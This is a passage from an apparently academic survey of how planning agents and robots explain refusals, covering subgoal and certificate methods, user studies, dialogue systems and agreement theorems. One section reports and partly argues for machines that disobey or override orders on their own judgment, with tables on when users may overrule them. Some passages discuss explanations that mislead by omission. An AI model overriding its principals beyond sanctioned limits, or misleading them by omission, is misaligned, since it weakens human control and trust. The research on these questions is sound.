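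The result depends on the ban being absolute. In the 2018 paper, avoiding water is only a preference, and the drone gives it up when it needs to get home. If such a drone refused the delivery, it would have to explain how much weight it gives to avoiding water compared with completing the task. The planning model has no penalty for leaving a goal unmet, so the designer would have to add one. The operator couldn't observe this penalty directly and might have to infer it from what the drone does in similar cases.

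### When either reason would be enough

The drone's two reasons only work together. In other cases, either of two reasons would justify a refusal by itself, so a minimal explanation could use either one. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), studied which reasons people want to hear in such cases. Their 97 participants watched videos in which a person ordered a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person. The cup was empty or contained water or hot coffee. The order was wrong, and the robot was likely to fail at it, to varying degrees.

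Each participant saw three of these orders and chose one of four replies to each. Of the 291 choices, 132 were for a reply that mentioned only that the act was wrong, and 126 were for one that also mentioned the robot's limited ability. Only 13 were for a reply that mentioned limited ability alone, and 20 were for a refusal with no reason. These preferences did not vary with how wrong or how difficult the act was.

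If the robot says only that it can't throw accurately, it implies that it would throw the coffee if it could. The explanation is true but misleads by omission. If the robot says only that throwing the coffee would be wrong, it may imply that it is able to do it, yet many participants preferred that reply. Hanson and colleagues had already told them what the robot could do, though, so mentioning its ability would not have corrected a false belief. People who don't know a robot's limits may want to hear about them more often.

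### Naming the subgoal that fails

The drone has only two routes to rule out, but in a larger task an agent can't go through every possible plan with the person. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) proposes naming a necessary subgoal that the agent cannot reach. In its example, someone asks for a taxi for herself and three friends, and the booking system replies that they need two taxis. Any plan that uses one taxi has to reach a point where the taxi holds three passengers. A new city rule allows only two, so the system can explain the refusal by naming that point and the rule.

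An impossible task has no plans from which to extract subgoals, so the method first makes the task easier:

1. The agent considers simplified versions of its model with some facts removed, along with any conditions that depend on them. Every plan that worked before still works, and new ones may appear. The agent looks for the simplest version in which the task is still impossible.
2. It then simplifies the model a little more, so that the task becomes solvable, and finds subgoals that every plan in this easier version must achieve. Planning researchers call these landmarks.
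3. It returns to the impossible version and tests the landmarks in order. The explanation names the first one it cannot reach after achieving the earlier ones, and gives the facts the person needs to understand why.

If the agent can reach all the landmarks, it names the final goal instead. Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the method with a planetary rover on a grid. If the agent ignores the rocks, the rover can reach its goal, but only by passing through a particular square. With the rocks back in the model, the rover can't get to that square. The agent explains this by telling the person where the rocks are and which square they cut off.

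For the delivery drone, removing the battery limit makes the detour possible. The drone would have to collect the package, deliver it and return. Suppose the detour uses 7 units each way. With 10 units, the drone can make the delivery but has only 3 left for the return, so the return is the subgoal that fails. An operator who knows this and has a colleague at the destination might ask for a one-way delivery instead.

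Later facts can't undo this kind of explanation, though they can undo the Fetch's one-fact explanation. Adding detail to the simplified model can only remove plans, so a task that has become impossible stays impossible. This assumes the person's model is a simplified version of the agent's, with details missing but nothing false added.

The person may respond to a refusal by suggesting a way to do the task, which Sreedharan and colleagues call plan advice. The agent adds the suggestion to the task as a constraint, then looks for the subgoal that fails. The person's foil can therefore be a rough outline instead of a complete plan. The same method can explain why a condition the person has set makes an otherwise possible task impossible.

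The researchers tested it on problems from five standard planning domains. When the agent knew the person's model, the average time per domain ranged from half a second to nearly six minutes. The explanations averaged 3.4 to 12 model updates, depending on the domain. The person may therefore have to absorb quite a few facts along with a single subgoal.

They also ran two user studies on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants read a conversation in which Bob presents a plan for moving a package, Alice asks for an alternative, and Bob has to explain why the alternative is impossible. In the first study, participants could choose the failed subgoal alone, the subgoal with one example of a failed plan, or a list of three failed plans. Of 39 valid responses, 94.8% favoured one of the two shorter explanations, and 51.28% favoured the subgoal alone.

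The second study replaced the list with a single failed plan and no subgoal. 75.4% of participants chose an explanation that included the subgoal, and 44.2% wanted both the subgoal and the example. The paper reports 60 valid responses, although these percentages fit 61 better. A concrete failure apparently helps many people even when the subgoal would be enough in theory. But participants judged someone else's conversation, and the studies measured which explanation they preferred, not whether they understood or could check it.

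More recent work extends the idea to tasks that involve continuous change, such as a draining battery. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) looks for waypoints that every plan must pass through, and explains why a task is impossible by showing that one of them can't be reached. It still describes explaining impossible tasks as a largely open and understudied problem.

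### Proofs that no plan exists

A planner can name a subgoal it failed to reach without proving that the subgoal is unreachable. A formal certificate of unsolvability is a proof that a task is impossible, written so that a separate program can check it. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017) developed such certificates in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* because existing tools could check a plan but not a claim that no plan existed. To discourage guessing, one planning competition had a rule that disqualified planners from a domain if they wrongly reported a task as impossible.

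Their certificate is a set of states, S, with three properties:

- S contains the starting state.
- S contains no state in which the goal is achieved.
- No action leads from a state in S to a state outside it.

The agent starts inside S and can never leave, so it can never reach the goal. A short version of the work, *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning* by Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018), illustrates this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to marked squares. Once a box is against an outer wall, the player can push it along the wall but never away from it. If the box's target is not along that wall, the states with the box against the wall form a certificate.

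If the drone has nowhere to recharge, its refusal also has a certificate. S contains every state in which the battery has less charge than the rest of the permitted trip requires. The drone starts in S, with 10 units for a trip that needs 14. Flying uses at least as much charge as it subtracts from the amount still needed, so the drone stays in S. At the goal, the drone needs no more charge, and the battery's charge can't be negative, so the goal is outside S.

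People can follow these two certificates because a single sentence describes each set. Planners usually produce large logical structures, whose sizes Eriksson and colleagues measure in mebibytes. Sreedharan and colleagues note that such certificates suit automatic verification better than human understanding. The person can still have an independent program check one without trusting the planner.

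Producing a certificate can still be difficult. Eriksson and colleagues tested two versions of a planner, with limits of 30 minutes and 2 GiB of memory. The first version found 212 tasks impossible and produced certificates for 136 of them, and the checker verified 123 within four hours each. The second found 223 tasks impossible and produced 191 certificates, of which the checker verified 155. Dannenhauer and colleagues write that proving that no plan exists is generally infeasible, and suggest that the person and the agent explore alternatives together. The certificate results are more encouraging, but an agent would still need another kind of explanation for many tasks.

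Two papers describe certificates that could support refusals on other grounds. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) shows how planners can prove that no cheaper plan exists. An agent could use such a proof to justify refusing a request when even the cheapest plan exceeds a budget. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) covers tasks in which actions take time and can overlap, which would suit refusals based on deadlines. Its certificate checker is formally verified, which reduces the risk that a bug makes it accept a false proof.

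A certificate proves only that the refusal follows from the agent's model. If the drone's gauge shows 10 units when the battery holds 16, the proof is valid but the refusal is still a mistake.

### What a refusing machine owes the person

Mirsky (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that AI teammates should sometimes disobey, as a guide dog does when its handler tells it to walk into traffic. Before a machine overrides an order, it should follow five steps. It needs to know its standing goals, such as keeping the handler safe, and then work out what the handler wants now and how they plan to get it. Next, it checks whether this plan conflicts with its standing goals. If it does, the machine proposes an alternative, asks for clarification or, if necessary, overrides the order.

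The machine therefore needs an estimate of the human's model. Mirsky gives the example of a guide robot whose handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads towards a crossing they can't safely use. A robot that understands where the handler is going can suggest another route early, instead of refusing to cross when they get there.

Mirsky considers transparent reasoning and explainable overrides essential, and wants human designers to keep ultimate control. A system can also explain itself gradually. Mirsky cites a study by Vered and colleagues in which operators trusted a system more and performed better when they could request information as needed than when they received a fixed sequence of explanations.

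Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that enabling a machine to refuse is pointless unless it can give considered reasons, and that it is irresponsible never to let people overrule it. They say a justification must show why the machine couldn't reasonably have decided otherwise, and that the evidence it needs depends on the kind of refusal.

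| Ground for refusing | What the machine should provide | Can the user overrule it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task isn't feasible | A record of what it tried and what happened | No |
| Danger to the user | A safety analysis | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | A safety analysis | No |
| Danger to the machine | A safety analysis | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | The norm and the reasons for it | Yes |
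| The machine has a more efficient use of its time | Its responsibilities and their priority | In an emergency |

To overrule a refusal, the user must have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. For ethical and legal refusals, Slavkovik and colleagues also want a structured dialogue, because the user may dispute the norm itself.

Under the table, whether a user can overrule a refusal depends on how the machine classifies its reason. Users can't overrule a refusal that protects nearby workers, partly because those workers haven't consented to the risk. But the people who would receive phishing emails haven't consented either. Slavkovik and colleagues use phishing as an example of an unethical request, and the table would let a user insist on such a request. If the machine classified the same refusal as preventing harm to others, the user couldn't overrule it. A person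 who wants to contest a refusal therefore needs to know how the machine classified its reason, as well as the reason itself.

Existing rebel agents don't yet meet these standards. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) tested simulated drones with built-in directives, such as staying out of danger zones. Five drones flew to assigned destinations on a grid where the zones could move. One type of drone ignored the directives, another stopped if its next move would break one, and a third looked for a way around. The third type reached an average of 4 to 4.5 of the five destinations, while those that stopped reached 2 to 2.5. Neither type entered a danger zone. The drones that ignored the directives reached 2 to 3 destinations and entered the zones 4 to 6 times per run.

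The drones that replanned often didn't need to refuse, but the software doesn't explain their decisions. Each directive is a test that returns true or false, so the software can detect a violation without representing why the rule exists. It could report which directive stopped a drone, but not the reasons for that directive, which Slavkovik and colleagues would require. If an action would break several directives, the software arbitrarily picks one to respond to, and an explanation that named only that one could leave out other sufficient reasons for refusing. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues leave explanations, justifications and user overrides to future work.

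## When the agent does not know what the human believes

The delivery drone's explanation has two updates because the operator lacks exactly two facts, and the method assumes the drone knows this. In practice, an agent rarely has such a complete record of what a person believes about it. Researchers have found several ways to do without one, but each requires other information instead.

### One explanation for every possible listener

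Sreedharan and colleagues begin with an agent that is unsure about only some items in the person's model. The agent marks each of these items as possible and can give each one a probability. With k uncertain items, the person could hold any of 2<sup>k</sup> models. A conformant explanation is a single set of updates that makes the agent's plan best in all of them.

Suppose the Fetch doesn't know which of three facts the person knows: the arm rule, the torso rule and the tuck effect. The person's model could then be any of the eight in the earlier table. If the robot knew which one, it would need at most one update, and none in four of the cases. Since it doesn't, it needs two updates, the tuck effect and either rule. The arm rule alone would fail for someone who knows the torso rule but not the tuck effect.

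These pairs are also the minimally monotonic explanations from the earlier example. An explanation that stays complete no matter which true facts the person learns later also works no matter which true facts they already knew.

The agent can check two models instead of every model the person could hold. One is the most permissive, in which the goal is easiest to reach, and the other is the most restrictive. If the agent's plan is optimal in the permissive model and works in the restrictive one, it is optimal in all the models between them.

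An agent could also accept a small risk of failure in return for a shorter explanation. The book defines the robustness of an explanation as the total probability of the models in which it works. Say there is a 30% chance that the person knows the torso rule and, independently, a 50% chance that they know the tuck effect. The arm rule alone fails only if they know the torso rule but not the tuck effect, and the probability of that is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Its robustness is therefore 0.85, while a conformant explanation has a robustness of 1.

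The same calculation works for a team whose members believe different things, if the agent combines their models into one uncertain model. Everyone then hears the same explanation, including parts they already know. In the book's rescue task, four uncertain items give 16 possible models, and the conformant explanation has three updates, one of which the commander already knew. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that telling people what they already know can annoy them and reduce their trust in the robot.

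A conformant explanation covers only the possibilities on the agent's list. If the list omits the belief that the Fetch can throw the block, the explanation may fail for a person who holds that belief.

### Asking before explaining

A conditional explanation mixes updates with questions. The Fetch could first ask whether the person thinks it has to lower its torso before moving. If they say no, it only needs to explain the arm rule, and if they say yes, it only needs to explain the tuck effect. Either way, that update is enough whether or not the person knows the other fact, so the question reduces the explanation from two updates to one.

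However, a person who says no is wrong about the robot, and the robot leaves the mistake uncorrected to keep the explanation shorter. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that such questions try to exploit what the person doesn't know, and that this could count as lying by omission. They add that people also select from the available reasons when they explain things. But the person's answer gives the Fetch direct evidence of a false belief, so its silence is harder to excuse than leaving out a detail the person might already know.

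The wording of the question matters too. In the book's example, the robot asks whether the commander is aware that a path has collapsed. If she says yes, the robot's route already looks best to her, so the robot explains nothing more and she doesn't find out that it can't use its hands. The formal method treats a question as leaving the person's beliefs unchanged, but a commander who didn't know about the collapse would learn of it from being asked "are you aware that the path has collapsed?" If the Fetch asked about its torso in this way, a person who knew only the arm rule would learn the torso rule from the question, and the robot's plan would then look impossible to them.

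An agent with no list of the person's possible beliefs can assume that the person has a simplified version of its own model, or even an empty one in which every plan seems to work. It then supplies only the details that rule out the person's foil. This can work even if the person holds false beliefs about those details, but those beliefs may also lead them to doubt steps in the agent's own plan. The book suggests letting them ask about each of these steps.

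### Learning from people's reactions

Another approach is to predict which messages will make a robot's behaviour understandable, without working out what people believe. Sreedharan, Olmo Hernandez and colleagues tried this in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019). People watch the robot, read some messages about it, and label each of its steps as understandable or not. From these labels, a program learns to predict how a given set of messages will affect a person's reaction to a given step. The agent then chooses the set of messages that minimises

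(cost of the messages) + α · (number of steps that people would still find puzzling),

where α sets how much a puzzling step matters.

The researchers tested this with a simulated warehouse robot that sometimes detours to a station where it recharges its battery and must take fragile boxes for inspection. They recruited 45 people on Mechanical Turk and gave them the same basic facts about the robot. Each participant watched eight runs in which the robot had a full battery and a fragile box. Before each run except the first, they read one of seven messages, shown in random order. The researchers excluded seven people who found nothing puzzling in the first run, and trained a decision tree on the labels from the other 38.

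The tree's average score in cross-validation was 0.935. But a program that called every step understandable would have been right about 93% of the time on one test sample, because only about 7% of the labels in that sample marked a step as puzzling.

More usefully, the tree predicted that people would accept the detour after reading only that fragile boxes need inspection at the station. They could infer from this that the box was fragile. A minimally complete explanation would also have stated that the box was fragile, so the learned explanation was shorter than the one the formal theory requires.

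This method assumes that new users have beliefs similar to those of the people who provided the labels, and that users judge each step by the current situation alone. When the researchers simulated a person who also kept track of which places the robot had visited, they needed a more complex program, which was about 80% accurate. They suggest grouping users by type and training a separate program for each group.

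The labels also record only whether a step seemed understandable, so a false message that satisfied people would score as highly as a true one. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the method does not require the messages to be true. Unlike in the original framework, the designer must make sure the list contains only true messages.

### Weighing uncertain beliefs

People are often unsure what they believe, and agents are unsure what people believe. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* represents both kinds of uncertainty by giving a weight to each statement in the person's knowledge base. The probability of a possible state of the world is proportional to e raised to the sum of the weights of the statements that are true in it. The person therefore thinks a state is less likely if it contradicts beliefs with large weights.

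One of the paper's abstract examples can be illustrated with a robot that takes a detour because a corridor is blocked. The robot's knowledge base contains three statements: the corridor is blocked, the robot takes the detour if the corridor is blocked, and a crew walked through the corridor this morning. The person also believes a crew walked through, and thinks this means the corridor can't be blocked. Each of these two beliefs has a weight of 2. The person has no opinion about the detour, so its probability is 0.5.

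If the person accepts that the corridor is blocked and that the robot takes the detour when it is, they will be certain of the detour. But given their other beliefs, the probability that both statements are true is just under 0.1. One of those beliefs is that a corridor can't be blocked if a crew walked through it earlier. The robot should therefore also tell them that it can be. Once they give up that belief, the probability rises to 0.5.

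The paper measures both improvements together. If φ is the decision, ε<sup>+</sup> the statements to add and ε<sup>−</sup> the statements to give up, the explanatory gain is

log<sub>2</sub> [P(φ | ε<sup>+</sup>) / P(φ)] + log<sub>2</sub> [P(ε<sup>+</sup> | ¬ε<sup>−</sup>) / P(ε<sup>+</sup>)].

The first term measures how much the explanation supports the decision, and the second measures how much easier it becomes to believe once the person rejects the conflicting statements. Another measure, explanatory power, also gives higher scores to explanations the person already finds likely.

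The definition only requires an explanation to make the decision more probable, so the person may still have considerable doubt. Finding the exact probability of a statement is also #P-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Most importantly, the agent needs to know the person's beliefs and their weights in advance, and the paper leaves how to obtain them to future work.

### Letting the person argue back

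An agent doesn't need a prior estimate of the person's beliefs if the person can say what still puzzles them. *DR-HAI* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) presents a formal dialogue for this purpose. The person starts by asking about a decision, and the agent replies with an argument, which is a minimal set of statements from its knowledge base that implies the decision. The person can then question any of those statements or offer a counterargument, and the agent can support the statement or refute the counterargument. Both can see a record of what each has said. When neither has anything new to add, they agree to disagree.

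Vasileiou and colleagues chose this ending because they want the person to understand the agent's view, not necessarily to share it. They proved that every dialogue ends, because both sides have finite knowledge and cannot repeat a move. They also proved that every dialogue succeeds, meaning that the decision follows from the person's picture of the agent once the person adds the agent's arguments to it and drops whatever conflicts with those arguments.

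This is a weak form of success. In the paper's example, the dialogue counts as successful even though the person's last move is an objection that the agent can't answer. The proof assumes that the person takes in the agent's arguments, so experiments are needed to show whether people actually understand more.

Dialogue also drops the goal of keeping explanations short. In the largest simulated case, the two sides made 155 moves and the person's knowledge base received 72 updates. These updates made it 39.3 percentage points more similar to the agent's, compared with a gain of 19.5 points from a single explanation. The researchers use this similarity to estimate understanding, but it tends to rise whenever the agent says more.

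The user study used a fictional home robot called Roomie that has lost its internet connection. The causes include an outdated app, an expired licence for the wired connection and a low battery. Of the 100 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, 97 finished. One group received a single model reconciliation explanation, based on the assumption that they knew everything in the scenario's introduction. The other group could choose from four follow-up questions and stop whenever they liked. Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions about the problem and rated their satisfaction.

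| | Participants | Comprehension (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue | 48 | 2.60 | 3.56 |
| Dialogue, more than one question asked | 37 | 2.94 | 3.73 |

The differences between the two groups were statistically significant. But participants in the dialogue group could obtain more information, so the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the chance to object. A longer single explanation might have reduced the difference. The last row is also less informative than the others, because it excludes less engaged participants from only one group.

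### A language model between the person and the planner

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to let people ask questions in their own words, as in ordinary conversation, instead of choosing from four prepared questions. One copy of the model translates the question into a formal query, and conventional software computes the answer. Another copy puts the answer into plain language, and a third suggests questions.

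The system explains conflicts between goals instead of differences between models. If a parent can't both cook dinner and take the children to an evening match, the system identifies the two goals as a minimal conflict. It also finds the smallest sets of goals the parent could drop to make the rest possible. It doesn't need to estimate what the parent believes, because the parent's questions show what they want to know.

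In the user study, 131 participants planned a family's afternoon from 19 possible activities. Each activity had a point value, and the activities conflicted in 224 ways. Participants had 15 minutes to score as many points as possible, up to a maximum of 27. The researchers randomly assigned 66 participants to the language model interface and 65 to an interface with fixed questions and template answers.

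| | Language model | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score (out of 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average number of questions asked | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not statistically significant, but participants rated the language model interface as significantly more helpful for improving their plans and making the task easier. Those who asked it more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), while the template group showed no such pattern. The conversations may have helped, or more capable or motivated participants may have asked more questions.

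The researchers checked 100 of the questions by hand and found that the model had translated 91 correctly. Most of the errors led it to ask for unnecessary clarification or to answer without consulting the planning software. They did not measure the accuracy of its summaries of the software's answers. The study therefore shows that people found these explanations more helpful, but not that they were as reliable as the fixed templates. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, partly for its speed and cost. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes, but its summaries would still need checking against the formal answers, which the system could show alongside them.

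### Building an explanation from the person's own concepts

All these methods assume that the agent and the person can describe the task in the same terms. An agent that learned to play a video game from the contents of the console's memory has no such description to share. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) has the person supply the terms, which for the game Montezuma's Revenge might include "on the ladder" or "skull on the left". For each concept, the person or a script provides examples of game states where it applies and where it doesn't, and a program called a classifier learns to recognise it.

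Suppose the person asks why the character didn't just walk left instead of jumping over a skull. The agent looks for a missing precondition:

1. It lists the concepts that are absent from the state where walking left fails.
2. It samples similar states in which walking left works.
3. It rules out any concept that is absent from one of those states, since the action evidently doesn't require it.
4. It names a concept that remains, such as "no skull on the left".

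If the person's plan would work but cost more than the agent's, the agent looks for concepts that explain the extra cost. For example, it might say that attacking when a skull is on the left costs at least 500, while its own plan costs 20 in total.

A concept can survive this process by luck, especially if it is present in almost every state. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore estimate how likely it is to be a real precondition. If the classifier makes no mistakes and the samples are independent, their method amounts to this formula:

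P(precondition) = q / (q + (1 − q) · f<sup>n</sup>),

where q is the probability before sampling, f is how often the concept is present in general, and n is the number of successful states observed, all of which contained it. Suppose q is 0.5 and n is 5. If the concept is present in half of all states, the probability rises to 0.97. If it is present in 99% of them, the probability rises only to 0.51, because the agent would expect to see it that often anyway.

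Classifiers make mistakes, so the agent lowers a concept's probability when the concept seems absent, and drops it only when that probability falls below a threshold (0.01 in the experiments). The method found the correct concept in every test. In one case, the concept was so common that its probability was only 0.511, although the agent had ruled out all the others after about 100 samples. A system that withheld explanations with a probability below, say, 0.9 would have withheld this correct one.

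If no concept survives, the person's list is incomplete. The agent can then show them one state where the action fails and another where it works, and ask what is different. This helps if they forgot to mention a concept, but not if they have never heard of it. The book describes no general method for teaching people new concepts.

Sreedharan and colleagues also warn that explanations built from a person's own concepts can easily confirm what that person already thinks. If the true precondition isn't among those concepts but one of them nearly always accompanies it, the agent could name that concept instead with high confidence. The explanation would be unfaithful, and the person would have little reason to suspect it.

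The researchers asked 20 students to choose between an explanation that named the missing precondition and one that only pointed out the failed action, and 19 preferred the first. For explanations about cost, 16 of 20 preferred the version that used concepts to a list of what each step cost. In another experiment, students played a puzzle game in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. When they made an invalid move, one group learned which precondition was missing, while the other saw a picture highlighting the parts of the screen that an AI player would focus on. The 23 students in the first group took 44 seconds on average to finish the game, and the 25 in the second took 134 seconds. This difference is good evidence that the explanations helped people do the task, and it is stronger evidence than a preference rating.

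### What a wrong guess costs

An agent that underestimates what a person knows will give a longer explanation than necessary, while one that overestimates it may leave out something the person needs. Suppose the delivery drone wrongly assumes that the operator has seen its battery gauge, so it mentions only the ban on flying over water. This is the smallest explanation that would work for someone who had seen the gauge, but to this operator the refusal still looks like a mistake or an excuse.

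The wrong guess also makes the explanation less honest. The drone's statement is true, and the rule did contribute to the refusal, but the explanation unintentionally misleads by omission. A redundant fact would have taken the operator only a few seconds to read. An agent that is unsure what someone knows should therefore usually include the extra fact, particularly when it refuses a request, because the person can't discover the omission by watching the outcome.

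An agent can also state its assumptions. In one of the faster methods in Sreedharan and colleagues' book, the agent guesses the beliefs it is unsure of, finds an explanation that works if the guesses are right, and then asks the person to confirm them. If any are wrong, it uses the answers to continue the search. The drone would ask whether the operator knew that the battery held only 10 units, and by asking, it would inform an operator who did not know.

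## Differences in values, and disagreements in which the agent is wrong

An agent can know exactly what a person believes and still fail to settle a disagreement with them, because the two may want different things or the agent may be wrong.

Suppose a resident of a care home asks an assistive robot to take her for a walk. The robot estimates a 1 in 20 chance that she will slip on ice. It scores the walk at 10 points and a fall at minus 400, so it refuses because the expected loss from a fall, 20 points, is greater than the value of the walk. With these invented numbers, we can separate disagreements that look alike from the outside.

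### Facts, purposes and values

The resident may agree that a fall would be a loss of 400 points but think that staff have gritted the path, which would make the chance of a fall only 1 in 200. The robot tells her that nobody has gritted it. This corrects both her model of the robot and her own belief about the path, so she no longer wants to go.

She may instead be wrong about what the robot is for. She thinks its job is to help with whatever she asks, but the care home bought it to help residents indoors. Once she learns this, the refusal makes sense, and she may be happy to ask a carer. But if she thinks the home should let the robot work outdoors, she still has a dispute with the home, because looking up the robot's purpose doesn't settle what that purpose should be.

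Finally, she may accept every fact and still assign a fall a penalty of only 100 points, because she would rather take the risk than spend the winter inside.

| | Chance of a fall | Cost of a fall | Expected loss | Is a 10-point walk worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | 1 in 20 | 400 | 20 | No |
| Resident who thinks the path is gritted | 1 in 200 | 400 | 2 | Yes |
| The same resident after the explanation | 1 in 20 | 400 | 20 | No |
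| Resident with different values: her picture of the robot after the explanation | 1 in 20 | 400 | 20 | No |
| Resident with different values: her own view after the explanation | 1 in 20 | 100 | 5 | Yes |

The explanation is complete for both residents, but only one of them agrees with the refusal. If the care home counted "reconciled" refusals, it would count both, and the total would not show how many residents still objected. It would need to ask each resident whether she could have predicted the refusal and whether she thinks it was right.

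The American philosopher Charles Stevenson similarly distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes one of his examples, in which John's mother doesn't want him to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway. Stevenson thought that moral disputes almost always involve both kinds of disagreement. A union and a company that argue about wages want different things, but they may also disagree about the cost of living and the company's profits. Beliefs affect attitudes, so facts are worth giving even when values differ. The resident might change her mind if she learned how long a broken hip takes to heal. But Stevenson concluded that some ethical disputes may have no rational resolution.

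The resident's disagreement can still be called a difference between models, since her model counts a fall as 100 and the robot's counts it as 400, but that description is no longer useful. When the models differ about grit, someone can look at the path to see which one to correct, whereas looking at the path doesn't show how much a fall should count.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Disagreements about facts can also outlast an explanation, though Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that under certain conditions they cannot. Two people must assign an event the same probability if they have the same prior and their current probabilities for the event are common knowledge, even if they have seen quite different evidence. Having the same prior means that they assigned the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. Common knowledge means that each person knows both current probabilities,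 knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The proof assumes that both people update their probabilities exactly as the evidence requires.

Aumann illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. Two people consider every degree of bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and estimates a 2/3 chance of heads on the next toss, while the other gets tails and estimates 1/3. When they tell each other their estimates, each can work out what the other saw. Together they have seen one head and one tail, so both change their estimate to 1/2.

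Agreement can take longer when people can infer less from each other's probabilities. Someone who makes four tosses and gets three heads also arrives at 2/3. If neither person knows how many tosses the other made, they can't tell how much evidence the other's probability is based on, and may not agree straight away. They will eventually agree if they keep exchanging revised probabilities.

Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In Aumann's example, a number is drawn at random from 1 to 4, and Ann and Ben each judge the probability that it is either 1 or 4. The number is 1. Ann learns only that it is 1 or 2, so her probability is 1/2. Ben learns only that it isn't 4, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability. But Ben can't be sure that Ann knows his, because as far as he knows the number could be 3. Ann would then know only that it was 3 or 4, and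 couldn't tell whether Ben's probability was 1/3 or 1.

Talking changes this. If Ben announces 1/3, Ann knows that the number isn't 4. If it were 3, she would now answer 0. When she answers 1/2, Ben learns that it must be 1 or 2, and he changes his answer to 1/2 as well.

The theorem helps to sort lasting disagreements by the assumption they break.

| Why the disagreement lasts | In the care home | Assumption it breaks |
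|---|---|---|
| Different starting points | The resident and the robot see the same forecast, but have always differed about how far to trust forecasts | Common prior |
| Distrust | She thinks the robot exaggerates risks, so the number it gives doesn't tell her what it really estimates | Common knowledge |
| Poor reasoning | She ignores the forecast because it is unwelcome, or the robot's software miscalculates the risk | Ideal reasoning |
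| Different values | Both put the chance of a fall at 1 in 20, but they weigh a fall differently | None |

Distrust belongs in the second row because, as Aumann notes, stating probabilities makes them common knowledge only if the two people trust each other. Similarly, a person who suspects that an agent's explanation for a refusal is an excuse has no reason to update on it.

The common prior is a strong assumption. According to *The Complexity of Agreement*, it would give people the same probabilities for every way of reading an ambiguous sentence and every way of weighing evidence. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) drops it on the grounds that an AI system can't be expected to share a prior with every person on every task. According to *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015), the proof also needs both people to have common knowledge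 of what their shared prior is and of how each of them updates it. A person who still doubts an agent's facts after a good explanation may therefore be reasonable.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior and ideal reasoning with a condition that software can meet. Each side's predictions must be right on average, given what the other side has just predicted. If both sides meet this condition over many conversations, then in all but a fraction δ of them they come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε<sup>2</sup>δ) messages. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is up to 1,000 messages, so a conversation could still be long. In a second version, each side names only the action it thinks best, and the limit falls to 100. But both sides then judge actions by the human's scores. In the care home, the robot would have to count a fall as 100 points,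 which would settle the dispute about values before the conversation began.

### When two predictors disagree

Aumann's two people share a prior but have different evidence. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) consider the opposite case, where two parties share the evidence but may have different priors. They show that if two predictive models disagree substantially, the disagreement can be used to find where at least one of them is wrong.

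Suppose the care home has records of 1,000 walks, and the robot and a physiotherapist each have a model that predicts the chance of a fall on each walk. For 200 of the walks, the robot's prediction is at least 10 percentage points higher. Its average for this group is 20%, while the physiotherapist's is 5%. The method then works as follows:

1. It checks what happened on those 200 walks. Residents fell on 14 of them, or 7%.
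2. It finds the model with the larger error. The robot's average is 13 points too high, and the physiotherapist's is 2 points too low.
3. It lowers the robot's predictions for the group by 13 points. Averaged over all 1,000 walks, this reduces the model's squared error by 0.2 × 0.13<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.003.
4. It compares the two models again and repeats the process until they disagree on few walks.

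This always works because the true average can't be close to two numbers that are far apart. If the models differ by more than ε on a fraction α of cases, one model gives the higher number in at least half of those cases. Within that group, at least one model's average must be wrong by ε/2 or more, and correcting it reduces the squared error by at least αε<sup>2</sup>/8. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end. The records must be ones that neither party used to build its model.

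Roth and colleagues stress that this guarantees agreement but not truth. The corrections stop once the models agree, even if both are still wrong. But each correction makes a model more accurate, so neither party has to concede just to end the argument.

The method depends on an outcome that both parties accept as the test, in this case whether residents fell. No record could show that the resident is wrong to count a fall as 100 points. If the home surveyed its residents and found that they put a fall at 150 on average, that would show that the robot's 400 is far from what the people it serves report, but not that 400 is an error or that this resident should raise her own figure to 150. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues in which two models also come to agree on the best action for each individual, but this still requires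 deciding first what makes an action best.

### Letting the person correct the agent

Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, drop the standard assumption that the agent's model is correct. The robot and the person each begin with part of the relevant information. Each has a policy, or way of choosing what to do, and a prediction of the other's policy. Explanations flow in both directions until

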